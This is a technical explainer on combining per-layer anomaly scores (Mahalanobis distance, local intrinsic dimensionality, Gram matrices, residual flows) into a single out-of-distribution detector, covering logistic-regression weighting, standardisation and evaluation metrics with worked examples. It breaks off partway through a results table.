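# Combining anomaly scores from several network layers into one detector

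## What is a layer's anomaly score, and why use more than one layer?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing, while a trained neural network is in use, that an input is unlike the network's training data. The network is usually a classifier, a program that takes an input such as a photograph and returns one class from a fixed list, even when no class on the list is right. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a skin lesion model used in a clinic and shown a different skin condition or a picture with no lesion. The model can still output the name of a lesion, often with high confidence. A detector is meant to flag the picture so that nobody relies on that output.

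An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the training data. An outlier comes from any other distribution and is often called "out-of-distribution" or "OOD" in the literature.

Each layer of a classifier turns the previous layer's numbers into new numbers, called its activations. The penultimate layer is the last layer of features before the class outputs. A detector can compare an input's activations at one layer with the training data's activations at the same layer and express the difference as a single number, the layer score. Here, a higher score always means a more unusual input, though many papers flip the sign and call it "confidence". The detector flags any input whose score exceeds a threshold, which engineers commonly set so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass.

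A detector that uses one layer can base its decision on that layer's score alone, but one that uses several layers has to combine their scores into a single number first. The function that combines them is called the aggregation rule.

### The Mahalanobis score at one layer

The most common layer score comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018). In an image network, a layer's output is a stack of feature maps, which are grids that record how strongly a pattern appears at each position in the image. Lee and colleagues average each grid to one number. This discards where the pattern occurred, but the remaining steps then take little computation. A layer with 512 feature maps gives a vector of 512 numbers, written $f_\ell(x)$ for input $x$ at layer $\ell$.

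Next they run the training set through the network and average these vectors within each class $c$, which gives a class mean $\mu_{\ell,c}$. They then subtract from every training vector the mean of its own class and record how the leftover deviations vary, and vary together, in a covariance matrix $\Sigma_\ell$. One matrix serves all the classes. The score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

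$$s_\ell(x)=\min_c\,(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c})^\top\,\Sigma_\ell^{-1}\,(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c})$$

The inverse covariance in the middle makes this different from ordinary distance. Suppose two features each have variance 1 within a class and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An input one unit above the class mean on both features has a squared distance of about 1.05, while an input one unit above on the first and one unit below on the second has a squared distance of 20. Both inputs are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but the second gets a larger value here because it breaks the pattern of the training data.

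Lee and colleagues motivate the formula theoretically. If the features of each class followed a Gaussian distribution, and all classes shared one covariance, then the probability of each class given the features would have exactly the form of a softmax output, the usual last step of a classifier. The converse does not hold, because a softmax classifier can work well on features that are not Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues write only that the features "might" be. As evidence, they report that assigning test images to the nearest class mean, in this distance, gives about the same accuracy as the softmax classifier. This is decent support for using the score at the penultimate layer, but much weaker support at earlier layers, where training does not directly push the classes into separate clusters. Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026), in *MM++*, add that the Gaussian assumption often fits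 the features of modern architectures badly.

Other scores assume less. A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the input to its k-th closest training example at that layer. It doesn't assume bell curves, but the detector has to store and search a large reference set. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with keeping one mean vector per class. A cosine score uses only the angle between the input's vector and the closest training vector, so it ignores length, which can matter. *CSI* (Tack and colleagues, 2020) studied networks trained by contrastive learning, which pulls altered copies of the same image together, and measured detection on single classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The angle alone reached an AUROC (a measure explained next) of 90.1%, the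 length alone 92.7%, and the two combined 93.3%.

### How to tell whether a detector is any good

The two most common measures are AUROC and the detection rate at 95%. AUROC is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random in-distribution input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The detection rate at 95% is the share of outliers flagged when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs.

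Suppose twenty in-distribution inputs score 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, and four outliers score 17.5, 18.5, 24 and 31. There are 80 ways to pair an outlier with an in-distribution input. The outlier scores higher in 17 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 75 of them, so the AUROC is 93.75%. To accept 95% of the in-distribution inputs, the detector must accept nineteen of the twenty, which a threshold such as 19.5 does. Two of the four outliers score above that threshold, so the detection rate at 95% is 50%.

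So a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss half the anomalies, and this happens with real networks too. When Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet (a common image network) on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, the plain Mahalanobis score at the final features had an AUROC of 93.9% and a detection rate of 54.5%. The older baseline, which uses the classifier's highest class probability, detected 32.5%.

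Many papers report FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. Its meaning depends on which class is called "positive", and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that some researchers choose in-distribution inputs while others choose outliers. If in-distribution inputs are positive, FPR95 is the share of outliers wrongly accepted, which is 100% minus the detection rate at 95%. If outliers are positive, it is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged once the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of outliers. In the example above, the first convention gives 50% for the same detector and scores. The second gives 15%, because catching all four outliers also flags the in-distribution inputs that scored 18, 19 and 20. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) traces the two versions through a series of papers that cite one another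 and switch between them without comment.

The first convention also has a practical advantage because its threshold depends only on in-distribution data and can stay fixed whatever outliers appear. AUROC is the same under both conventions, provided the sign of the score is flipped along with the labels. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (Darrin et al., 2023) treats outliers as positive, but its appendix defines AUROC as the probability that an in-distribution example gets a higher anomaly score than an outlier. Taken literally, that definition gives a perfect detector an AUROC of 0%, and the paper's results only make sense if it is reversed.

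### Why the layers disagree

Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look while the classes stay the same, as when a system trained on daytime street scenes runs at night. Semantic shift is the presence of classes or content absent from the training data, such as a bicycle when the system has no bicycle class. (Both examples are from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024).) One deployed system can easily encounter both. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists blurred or overexposed pictures, X-rays taken from the back instead of the front, children's scans given to a model for adults, and diseases missing from the training set.

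Different layers may register these differently because they respond to different features. Early layers compute simple local patterns such as edges and textures. Blur and sensor noise change those patterns directly, and *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that a simple probabilistic model of low-level feature statistics detects covariate shift almost perfectly. Training pushes late layers to separate the classes and discard everything else. Hossain and colleagues describe the end point of this as neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink into a tight cluster. An outlier can lose what distinguishes it along the way and land close to one of these clusters. Early layers could also miss an outlier that later layers detect. For example, a sharp, well-lit photograph of an unfamiliar animal has ordinary edges and may not look unusual until the later layers.

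Lee and colleagues found that scores from early blocks of layers often detected abnormal inputs better than the score from the final features. They trained a DenseNet, another image network, on CIFAR-10, computed the Mahalanobis score at successive blocks, and plotted the AUROC of each block's score used alone. The abnormal inputs were TinyImageNet (objects from other classes), LSUN (scenes such as rooms and buildings), SVHN, and adversarial images from DeepFool, an attack that alters pixels slightly to cause a wrong answer. They name TinyImageNet, LSUN and DeepFool as cases where early blocks did better, and they report similar trends for ResNet.

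Two of those three cases are weaker evidence than they appear. Lee and colleagues took their TinyImageNet and LSUN images from the code repository of an earlier detector, ODIN, and Tack and colleagues later found that the resized images in these sets contain artificial noise from a broken resizing operation. Tack and colleagues then wrote a detector that uses no neural network and measures only how much neighbouring pixels differ. It detected the commonly used outlier sets surprisingly well, but failed on LSUN and ImageNet images that they had resized properly. The early blocks of the DenseNet may therefore have been detecting bad resizing more than unfamiliar rooms. This objection doesn't apply to DeepFool, but an adversarial change also disturbs pixels. The curves are therefore good evidence that early layers detect pixel-level oddities, but rather poor evidence that they recognise new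 content.

Darrin and colleagues found a similar disagreement in text, where inputs aren't resized. They used transformer encoders (networks that turn a sentence into vectors, layer by layer) fine-tuned for classification, and computed three scores at every layer: the Mahalanobis distance, the cosine score, and a "depth" score that measures how central a point is in a cloud of training points. For a model fine-tuned on the sentiment of film reviews, the best layer depended on the outlier dataset and was rarely the last.

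The last layer may rarely be the best but still be close to the best. Across more than 180 pairs of in-distribution and outlier datasets, Darrin and colleagues compared it with an oracle that always picks the best single layer for each set of outliers. No real detector can do this, since it requires knowing the outliers, but the comparison shows how much the choice of layer can matter.

| Layer score | Average AUROC, last layer | Average AUROC, best layer chosen by the oracle |
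|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 92% | 95% |
| Cosine | 92% | 97% |
| Depth | 66% | 90% |

How much other layers can help depends heavily on the score computed at each one. Using the last layer lowers performance by three points on average with the Mahalanobis score and by twenty-four with the depth score.

Results from Karmacharya and colleagues suggest that knowing whether a shift is covariate or semantic isn't enough to choose the best layer for detecting it. They used a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They scored each layer with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a small set of active features. Earlier layers best separated ImageNet-C, a covariate shift consisting of corrupted ImageNet photographs, and Textures, which they classify as semantic shift. The final layer best separated NINCO, a semantic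 shift containing new classes, and ImageNet-R, a covariate shift consisting of artistic renditions of familiar classes.

*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) examined zero-shot vision models, which can classify images without training on the particular classes, and found that most architectures detect outliers best near the final layer. Using a single intermediate layer instead brought marginal and inconsistent gains at most. This might be partly because zero-shot models typically match images to text in the final layer's space, and earlier layers aren't trained for that comparison. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an early layer always helps.

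### What any aggregation rule is up against

One problem with adding up every layer's score is that the scores have different scales. For Gaussian features, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the correct class mean averages $d$, the number of features, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. An early layer with 64 features thus typically scores 64, give or take 11, and a late layer with 512 features scores 512, give or take 32. If an outlier raises only the early layer's score, by five standard deviations, it should be easy to detect. But it adds only about 57 to the sum, which has a standard deviation of about 34 for normal inputs if the two scores are independent, so the sum rises by only 1.7 standard deviations. Nearest-neighbour distances also differ in scale between layers, because they grow with the magnitude of a layer's activations. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain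 OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) rescales every layer's vector to length one for this reason before joining the layers together.

The scores are not independent either. Each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers, so an in-distribution input that looks a bit odd at one layer will tend to look odd at the next. If two normally distributed scores have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, a threshold set for 5% false alarms on their sum, assuming independence, would give almost 12%. A threshold taken from real in-distribution data avoids that error, but the sum still counts much of the same evidence twice. Hossain and colleagues also point out that an input can look ordinary at each layer separately while the combination matches no class in the training data, as with the two correlated features above, and no sum of separate scores will reveal this.

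The designer also has to choose the aggregation rule before knowing which layer the next outlier will disturb. Using only the final layer would have worked well on NINCO and ImageNet-R but less well on Textures. An equal average over all layers avoids depending on one layer, but it dilutes an anomaly that appears in only one. With twelve independent scores on a common scale, an anomaly of five standard deviations at one layer shifts the average by only 1.4 of the average's own standard deviations. Lee and colleagues learned the layer weights from sample outliers, which assumes that the next outlier will resemble the samples.

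## How does logistic regression choose the layer weights?

The aggregation rule of Lee and colleagues is a weighted sum. The detector multiplies each layer score by a fixed coefficient, its layer weight, and adds up the results:

$$s(x)=\sum_\ell w_\ell\,s_\ell(x)$$

Lee and colleagues call this a feature ensemble. They get the weights by fitting a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for telling two groups apart, to labeled in-distribution inputs and outliers. In 2026, Krumpl and colleagues described learned weights and plain averaging as common remedies when layers disagree.

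### The feature ensemble, step by step

Networks such as ResNet and DenseNet consist of a few large blocks of layers. Lee and colleagues take one score at the end of each block, so a ResNet with 34 layers gives only a handful of scores. For a new image, the detector does the following at each of these points:

1. It runs the image through the network and finds the nearest class mean by Mahalanobis distance.
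2. It changes every pixel slightly, in the direction that brings the image closer to that mean. This step is optional.
3. It runs the changed image through the network and computes the layer score again.

Then it multiplies the scores by their weights and adds them up.

The change in step 2 is

$$\hat x=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x s_\ell(x)\big)$$

The sign of the gradient $\nabla_x s_\ell(x)$ at each pixel shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the layer score. Every pixel then moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score. Unlike an adversarial attack, this change makes the image look more normal. It does the same to outliers, so it helps only if the scores of in-distribution inputs fall further. For a small $\varepsilon$, a score falls by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and the formula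 doesn't guarantee that this sum is larger for in-distribution inputs. Lee and colleagues therefore tune $\varepsilon$, trying eleven values from 0 to 0.2, where 0 switches the step off. The step also takes a fair amount of computation, because each layer has its own gradient and so needs its own altered image.

They tune the weights on 1,000 in-distribution images and 1,000 outliers, all separate from the test images. The tuning outliers come from the same dataset as the test outliers, so for a detector tested on SVHN house numbers, they tune the weights with other SVHN images. They fit new weights for each pair of in-distribution and outlier datasets.

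The weights are fit by nested cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation splits the data into parts, fits the model on all but one, and tests it on the part left out, repeating this for each part. The nested version splits the fitting portion again to choose settings such as $\varepsilon$, so the settings are evaluated on images that weren't used to choose them. This protects against overfitting to individual images but not to SVHN, since every part contains the same kind of outlier.

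Lee and colleagues use the negative of the distance as their layer score and label in-distribution inputs as positive. These two sign flips cancel, so they don't change the weights. They also use the logistic regression's output probability as the final score, instead of the weighted sum in the formula above. The probability rises whenever the sum rises, so both rank inputs in the same order and give the same AUROC.

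### How much the ensemble improves detection

Lee and colleagues tested the ensemble and the pixel change separately on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the outliers.

| Mahalanobis detector | Detection rate at 95% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Final features only | 54.51% | 93.92% |
| With the ensemble | 91.45% | 98.37% |
| With the pixel change | 92.26% | 98.30% |
| With both | 96.42% | 99.14% |

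The final features alone miss 45% of the outliers. Adding either the ensemble or the pixel change cuts this to 8 or 9%, and adding both cuts it to under 4%. The two techniques catch many of the same outliers, but the ensemble still removes more than half of the misses that remain after the pixel change. ODIN, an earlier detector that alters pixels to raise the classifier's highest class probability, misses 13.45%.

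This is a large improvement, but the experiment doesn't show that the learned weights caused it. In this comparison, Lee and colleagues don't include the best single block or an unweighted sum of the same scores. Either might have recovered much of the gain, because both would bring in the earlier layers. The comparison is also a little uneven, because the score at the final features has nothing to tune, while each of the other three detectors had access to 1,000 SVHN images before the test.

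With both techniques, the detection rate ranged from 82.5% to 100% across the 18 combinations of network, training set and outlier set that Lee and colleagues tried. Using the highest class probability as the score gave 16.7% to 79.8%. In all 18 cases, they fitted the weights on the same kind of outlier that they used in the test.

### The logistic model and the best weights

Write $\mathbf s$ for the list of an input's layer scores and $\mathbf w$ for the list of weights. Logistic regression models the probability that the input is an outlier as

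$$P(\text{outlier}\mid\mathbf s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\mathbf w^\top\mathbf s)}}$$

The log-odds of being an outlier are $b+\mathbf w^\top\mathbf s$, where $\mathbf s$ contains the layer scores. Logistic regression chooses the constant $b$ and the weights $\mathbf w$ that make the labels of the tuning examples as probable as possible. Each weight is the amount by which the log-odds change when that layer's score goes up by one *and all the other scores stay the same*. The second condition, which is easy to forget, explains most of the surprising weights.

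There is one case in which a short calculation gives the best weights exactly. Suppose the score lists of in-distribution inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mathbf m_0$ and covariance $S$. Those of outliers follow another Gaussian with the same covariance and mean $\mathbf m_1=\mathbf m_0+\mathbf d$, so $\mathbf d$ is the average amount by which outliers score higher at each layer. (Here $S$ describes how the layer scores vary together. It is a different matrix from $\Sigma_\ell$, which describes the features inside one layer.) Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ be the shares of outliers and in-distribution inputs. By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds are

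$$\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}-\tfrac12(\mathbf s-\mathbf m_1)^\top S^{-1}(\mathbf s-\mathbf m_1)+\tfrac12(\mathbf s-\mathbf m_0)^\top S^{-1}(\mathbf s-\mathbf m_0)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives the term $\mathbf s^\top S^{-1}\mathbf s$ twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. What remains is linear in the scores:

$$\mathbf d^\top S^{-1}\,\mathbf s\;+\;\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}-\tfrac12\,\mathbf d^\top S^{-1}(\mathbf m_0+\mathbf m_1)$$

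The weights are therefore $\mathbf w=S^{-1}\mathbf d$, and everything after the first term is the constant $b$. *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (2026) gives the same formula, which statisticians know as linear discriminant analysis. Any positive multiple of these weights ranks inputs the same way. The shares $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ affect only the constant, so tuning on equal numbers of outliers and normal images doesn't distort the weights, even if outliers are rare in practice.

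Under the assumptions, these weights are the best possible, even compared with combinations that are not weighted sums. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, implies that ranking inputs by the ratio of the two probability densities catches the most outliers at every rate of false alarms. The log-odds increase with this ratio, so they give the same ranking. *Transformation Discriminant Analysis for Constructing Optimal Biomarker Combinations* explains that medical researchers use the same argument to combine several blood tests into one diagnostic score. The resulting AUROC is $\Phi\big(\sqrt{\mathbf d^\top S^{-1}\mathbf d/2}\big)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

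The formula also solves the scale problem. In the earlier example with a 64-feature and a 512-feature layer, an outlier five standard deviations above normal at the early layer was only 1.7 standard deviations above normal in the plain sum. The best weights set the late layer's weight to exactly zero, so the outlier is again five standard deviations above normal in the combined score.

### Zero weights and negative weights

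With two layers whose scores both have variance 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, the best weights are proportional to

$$(d_1-\rho\,d_2,\;\; d_2-\rho\,d_1)$$

If the second layer doesn't separate the groups ($d_2=0$) and is uncorrelated with the first, its weight is zero. Lee and colleagues give this as a reason to learn the weights, because layers that don't help should get weights near zero and so not make the detector worse.

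When the layers' scores are correlated, a layer's weight can be a poor guide to how well that layer detects outliers on its own. For example, suppose two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.9, and outliers score 2 units higher than normal inputs at the first layer and 1 unit higher at the second. Each layer can detect outliers on its own, but the best weights are proportional to 1.1 and −0.8.

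| Aggregation rule | Weights | AUROC | Detection rate at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 1, 0 | 92.1% | 64% |
| Plain sum | 1, 1 | 86.2% | 46% |
| Best weights | 1.1, −0.8 | 97.3% | 86% |

The second layer gets a negative weight even though outliers score higher there. Most of the variation in the two scores is shared. Perhaps cluttered photographs score higher than plain ones at both layers, whether or not they are outliers. Subtracting the second score removes much of this shared variation and leaves the part in which outliers differ from other photographs. The unweighted sum adds up the shared variation, which is why it does worse than the first layer alone.

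If outliers scored 1.8 units higher at the second layer, its weight would be zero. That layer would be almost as good as the first by itself, but because the layers are correlated, a rise of 2 at the first already predicts a rise of 1.8 at the second, so the second adds no information. If outliers didn't score any higher at the second layer, its weight would be strongly negative, −1.8 against 2 for the first. The size of a layer's weight is therefore poor evidence of whether that layer can detect outliers by itself.

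### When the assumptions fail

Real layer scores don't meet these assumptions exactly. Even if a layer's features were Gaussian, its squared Mahalanobis distances would not be, and they would spread out more for outliers. At the 64-feature layer, scores for normal inputs have a standard deviation of 11. If a group of outliers has the same feature covariance but lies far enough from the class mean to score 121 on average, its scores have a standard deviation of about 19.

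If the two groups have different covariances, $S_0$ and $S_1$, the squared terms in the log-odds no longer cancel, so the ideal score is not a weighted sum. The weighted sum with the highest AUROC then has weights proportional to $(S_0+S_1)^{-1}\mathbf d$. *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data* applies this result, due to Su and Liu, to medical tests.

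Logistic regression fits the weights directly to the labels, without computing $S$ or $\mathbf d$, so it can still work well when the scores aren't Gaussian. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out that the log-odds are linear when the groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, but can be linear in other cases too. However, logistic regression doesn't benefit from Gaussian structure when the scores have it. *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (2025) describes the choice between the two methods as this trade-off. The ensemble has only a handful of weights and 2,000 labelled images to fit them on, so logistic regression, the more flexible method, seems the sensible choice.

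The two methods differ when some weighted sum separates the groups perfectly. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) notes that, in this case, logistic regression trained by gradient descent without a penalty on large weights learns the boundary farthest from the closest examples of both groups. A few borderline images can then determine the weights, while $S^{-1}\mathbf d$ depends on averages over all the images. Lee and colleagues report detection rates of 99.9% and above for several outlier sets on networks trained on SVHN, so some of their tuning sets were probably close to perfectly separable.

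### The need for labelled outliers

Logistic regression needs examples of both in-distribution inputs and outliers. With only in-distribution inputs, it could fit the labels perfectly by calling everything in-distribution, and the weights would be arbitrary. In the formula $S^{-1}\mathbf d$, a calibration set of in-distribution inputs is enough to estimate $S$ if the two groups share it, but estimating $\mathbf d$, the difference between outliers and in-distribution inputs, also requires outliers.

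A thousand outliers are plenty for estimating a handful of weights. Getting the right kind of outliers is harder, and it matters because $\mathbf d$ describes only the outliers used for tuning. Krumpl and colleagues found that the learned weights varied substantially with the outlier set used to fit them. Because a designer might have no outliers at all, Lee and colleagues also tried fitting the weights to adversarial images.

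### The origin in adversarial-example detection

The technique came from research on detecting adversarial examples, where researchers can make as many labelled examples as they want by running an attack on ordinary images.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, 2017) used logistic regression to combine two measurements. The first was the density of training examples around the input's features in the last hidden layer. The second was how much the network's output varied when they switched off random parts of the network. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the combination reached an AUROC of 92.6%. Feinman and colleagues criticised an earlier detector because it had to be trained on generated adversarial samples, which might not cover future attacks. But a logistic regression that separates adversarial images from normal ones needs such samples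 too, although it has far fewer parameters to fit.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, applied the same step to layers. Their layer score estimates how many dimensions the data seem to have around an input. On a flat sheet covered evenly with points, doubling the radius around one point takes in four times as many neighbours, while in a solid block it takes in eight times as many. So the number of dimensions can be worked out from how quickly neighbours accumulate. With $r_i$ as the distance to the $i$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

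$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

If most of the $k$ neighbours are nearly as far away as the farthest one, the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is high. Ma and colleagues expected high values for adversarial images. Normal images lie on a surface with relatively few dimensions, while an attack can alter any pixel and so tends to push an image off that surface.

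They computed this score at every layer, including the pooling and dropout steps, which gave 26 scores for their CIFAR-10 network. The logistic regression was trained on normal images, adversarial images, and normal images with random noise as large as the adversarial change. They labelled the noisy images as normal because a network should tolerate noise and a detector shouldn't flag it. They used nested cross-validation to choose $k$, as Lee and colleagues later did.

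Against the strongest attack tested, only the last eight layers of the CIFAR-10 network separated adversarial from other images on their own, but the combined detector reached an AUROC of 98.94%, compared with 93.77% for the two measurements of Feinman and colleagues. A later paper, *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), reports that when the detector was trained on attacks that aimed for a mix of confidence levels in the wrong answer, it performed poorly at every level.

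Lee and colleagues say they chose their weights by a strategy similar to that of Ma and colleagues. They also tested their detector on adversarial images, training the logistic regression on 10% of the original test images and their altered copies. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and the CW attack, the AUROC was 95.8% for their detector and 82.2% for local intrinsic dimensionality. Logistic regression set the weights in both detectors, so this difference must come from the layer scores and the pixel change.

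*Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) gave the logistic regression twelve scores per image, three from each of four layers. The three were the Mahalanobis score, local intrinsic dimensionality, and the score from a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training data. The combination had the best AUROC in 22 of 24 tests, counting one tie. It improved most on the attacks hardest to detect. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and attacked with CW, the three scores reached 72.8%, 86.9% and 89.0% separately and 92.2% together.

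Their results also suggest why fixed weights would have been hard to choose. The middle layers gave the best scores for FGSM, the simplest attack, while the last layer gave the best scores for BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps. For the other two attacks, the best layer changed with the training data. Craighero and colleagues acknowledge that choosing weights for an unknown attack could therefore be difficult or even impossible.

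### Residual flow: a better score with the same aggregation

In *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, Zisselman and Tamar (2020) changed the layer score but kept the aggregation rule. They saw no reason for features in the middle of a network to be exactly Gaussian, so they replaced the Gaussian with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns a layer's features into standard Gaussian noise. The probability density of the features then follows from the density of the corresponding noise and how much the flow stretches or compresses space at that point.

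They first prove that a *linear* flow, when fitted by maximum likelihood, is the same thing as a Gaussian with the usual mean and covariance. This gives them a safe starting point. They begin with the linear flow and add ten non-linear blocks, each of which splits its input into two halves and changes the second half depending on the first:

$$z_1=x_1,\qquad z_2=x_2\circ e^{q(x_1)}+t(x_1)$$

Here $q$ and $t$ are small neural networks, and $\circ$ multiplies the entries one by one. Both networks output zero at first, so each block leaves its input unchanged and the model is exactly the Gaussian one. Training then corrects the Gaussian where it fits badly, and stops when the fit to 10,000 held-out training images no longer improves. An ordinary flow without this starting point trained erratically in the paper's tests. Residual flow takes more work than a covariance matrix because each layer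 needs a separate flow for every class, which means a hundred flows per layer for a network trained on CIFAR-100.

The best evidence for residual flow comes from a test that used only one layer, so the result didn't depend on layer weights. At the first layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with TinyImageNet as outliers, residual flow had an AUROC of 98.4%, compared with 97.0% for the Mahalanobis score.

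For the full detector, Zisselman and Tamar fitted the layer weights by logistic regression on 1,000 in-distribution and 1,000 outlier images, as Lee and colleagues had. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the detection rate for LSUN scenes rose from 83.6% to 96.3%. Zisselman and Tamar followed the datasets of Lee and colleagues, so their TinyImageNet and LSUN results may come from the same badly resized images. SVHN images don't have this problem. On SVHN, the gains on the four networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 ranged from 0.1 to 9.1 points with the pixel change. Without the pixel change, residual flow did worse than the Mahalanobis detector with it on three of the four networks.

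## How can layer scores be put on a common scale without any outliers?

Without outliers, a designer can't fit a logistic regression, but can still measure each layer's typical scores. This requires only a calibration set of in-distribution inputs that the network didn't see in training.

Suppose normal inputs score 1000, 40 and 8 on average at three layers, with standard deviations of 100, 5 and 2. A new input scores 1000, 40 and 20. It matches the average at the first two layers but is six standard deviations above it at the third. Its raw total is 1060, compared with a normal average of 1048. If the layer scores are independent, normal totals have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100^2+5^2+2^2}\approx100.1$, almost all of it from the first layer, so the new total is only about 0.1 standard deviations above average, too little to reveal the anomaly.

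The usual remedy is to standardise each score, by subtracting the layer's normal mean $\mu_\ell$ and dividing by its normal standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$:

$$z_\ell(x)=\frac{s_\ell(x)-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

The input's scores become 0, 0 and 6, which add up to 6. For normal inputs this sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, so the input is now about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean.

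### Standardising as a choice of weights

Subtracting the means changes every input's total by the same amount, so a standardised sum ranks inputs exactly as a weighted sum with layer weights $1/\sigma_\ell$ does. If the scores are uncorrelated, the formula $S^{-1}\mathbf d$ from the previous section gives the best weights as $d_\ell/\sigma_\ell^2$, where $d_\ell$ is the average amount by which outliers score higher at that layer. These weights are proportional to $1/\sigma_\ell$ when $d_\ell$ is proportional to $\sigma_\ell$, so standardising is the best choice if outliers raise every layer's average score by the same number of standard deviations. Nobody can check this without outliers, but it's a reasonable guess.

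A designer can still give standardised scores different weights. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) standardises two detection scores using correctly classified validation images, then adds them with a weight of 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The paper calls 0.5 a default and doesn't claim it is optimal. On some networks, raising the weight further kept improving detection of outliers that resemble the training data, but on others it didn't.

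Scores with the same range can still need rescaling, because their spread can differ between layers. Karmacharya and colleagues take the cosine similarity between an input's features and the average features of its predicted class, and average it equally over the layers. Cosines always lie between −1 and 1, but if normal cosines vary by 0.01 at one layer and 0.1 at another, the second layer dominates the average.

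### The Gram matrix detector

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) divides each layer's score by its average on normal data. The detector looks for a mismatch between the predicted class and the network's intermediate activations. If the network labels a picture "dog" but the activations are unlike those for other dogs, the picture is probably an outlier.

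They describe a layer's activity by how strongly its feature maps are active in the same places. If the rows of a matrix $F_\ell$ hold the layer's feature maps, the Gram matrix $F_\ell F_\ell^\top$ contains one such number for every pair of maps. Researchers had earlier used these matrices to capture the texture and style of an image. Sastry and Oore found that outliers could pass as normal because many tiny activations added up to ordinary-looking values, so they also compute versions that emphasise strong activations:

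$$G_\ell^p=\big(F_\ell^p\,(F_\ell^p)^\top\big)^{1/p},\qquad p=1,\dots,10$$

The powers and roots apply to each entry separately. A layer with 64 feature maps has 2,080 distinct entries at each of the ten orders, and a layer with 512 has 131,328.

For every class, the detector records the minimum and maximum of each entry over the training images that the network assigns to that class. A new image's entry $v$ then has a deviation of

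$$\delta(v)=\begin{cases}0 & \min\le v\le\max\\[2pt](\min-v)/|\min| & v<\min\\[2pt](v-\max)/|\max| & v>\max\end{cases}$$

If an entry ranged from 2 to 5 in training, a value of 3 has a deviation of 0, a value of 6 has 0.2, and a value of 1 has 0.5. The layer score $\delta_\ell(x)$ adds up these deviations over all entries and orders, using the bounds for the predicted class. Finally, the detector divides each layer score by its average on validation images and adds the results:

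$$\Delta(x)=\sum_\ell\frac{\delta_\ell(x)}{\mathbb E_{\text{val}}[\delta_\ell]}$$

In practice, Sastry and Oore replace the individual entries of the matrix with its row sums. This saves a lot of computation and changes the results by less than half a percentage point.

The Gram detector uses no outliers at any stage. Sastry and Oore compared it with the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, whose layer weights they tuned on the same kind of outliers used in the test. Across 24 combinations of network, training set and outlier set, the Gram detector had the best detection rate in 15 and was about level with the best in 6. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it detected 97.6% of SVHN images, against 87.8% for the Mahalanobis detector. Lee and colleagues reported 96.4% for their detector here, so the real advantage may be much smaller.

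Many of the outliers were the badly resized images from the ODIN repository. On the same ResNet, the Gram detector detected 99.6% of resized LSUN scenes but 89.8% of cropped ones. The Gram detector also does poorly on outliers that resemble the training data. It detected only 33% of CIFAR-100 images, which show different classes in the same style, compared with 42% for the Mahalanobis detector.

### How much the division helps

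Sastry and Oore also tested a plain sum of the layer deviations. Averaged over the 24 combinations, the detection rate was 95.7% with the division and 90.4% without it. The results for SVHN outliers show how uneven the benefit was:

| Network and training set | Divided by normal average | Plain sum |
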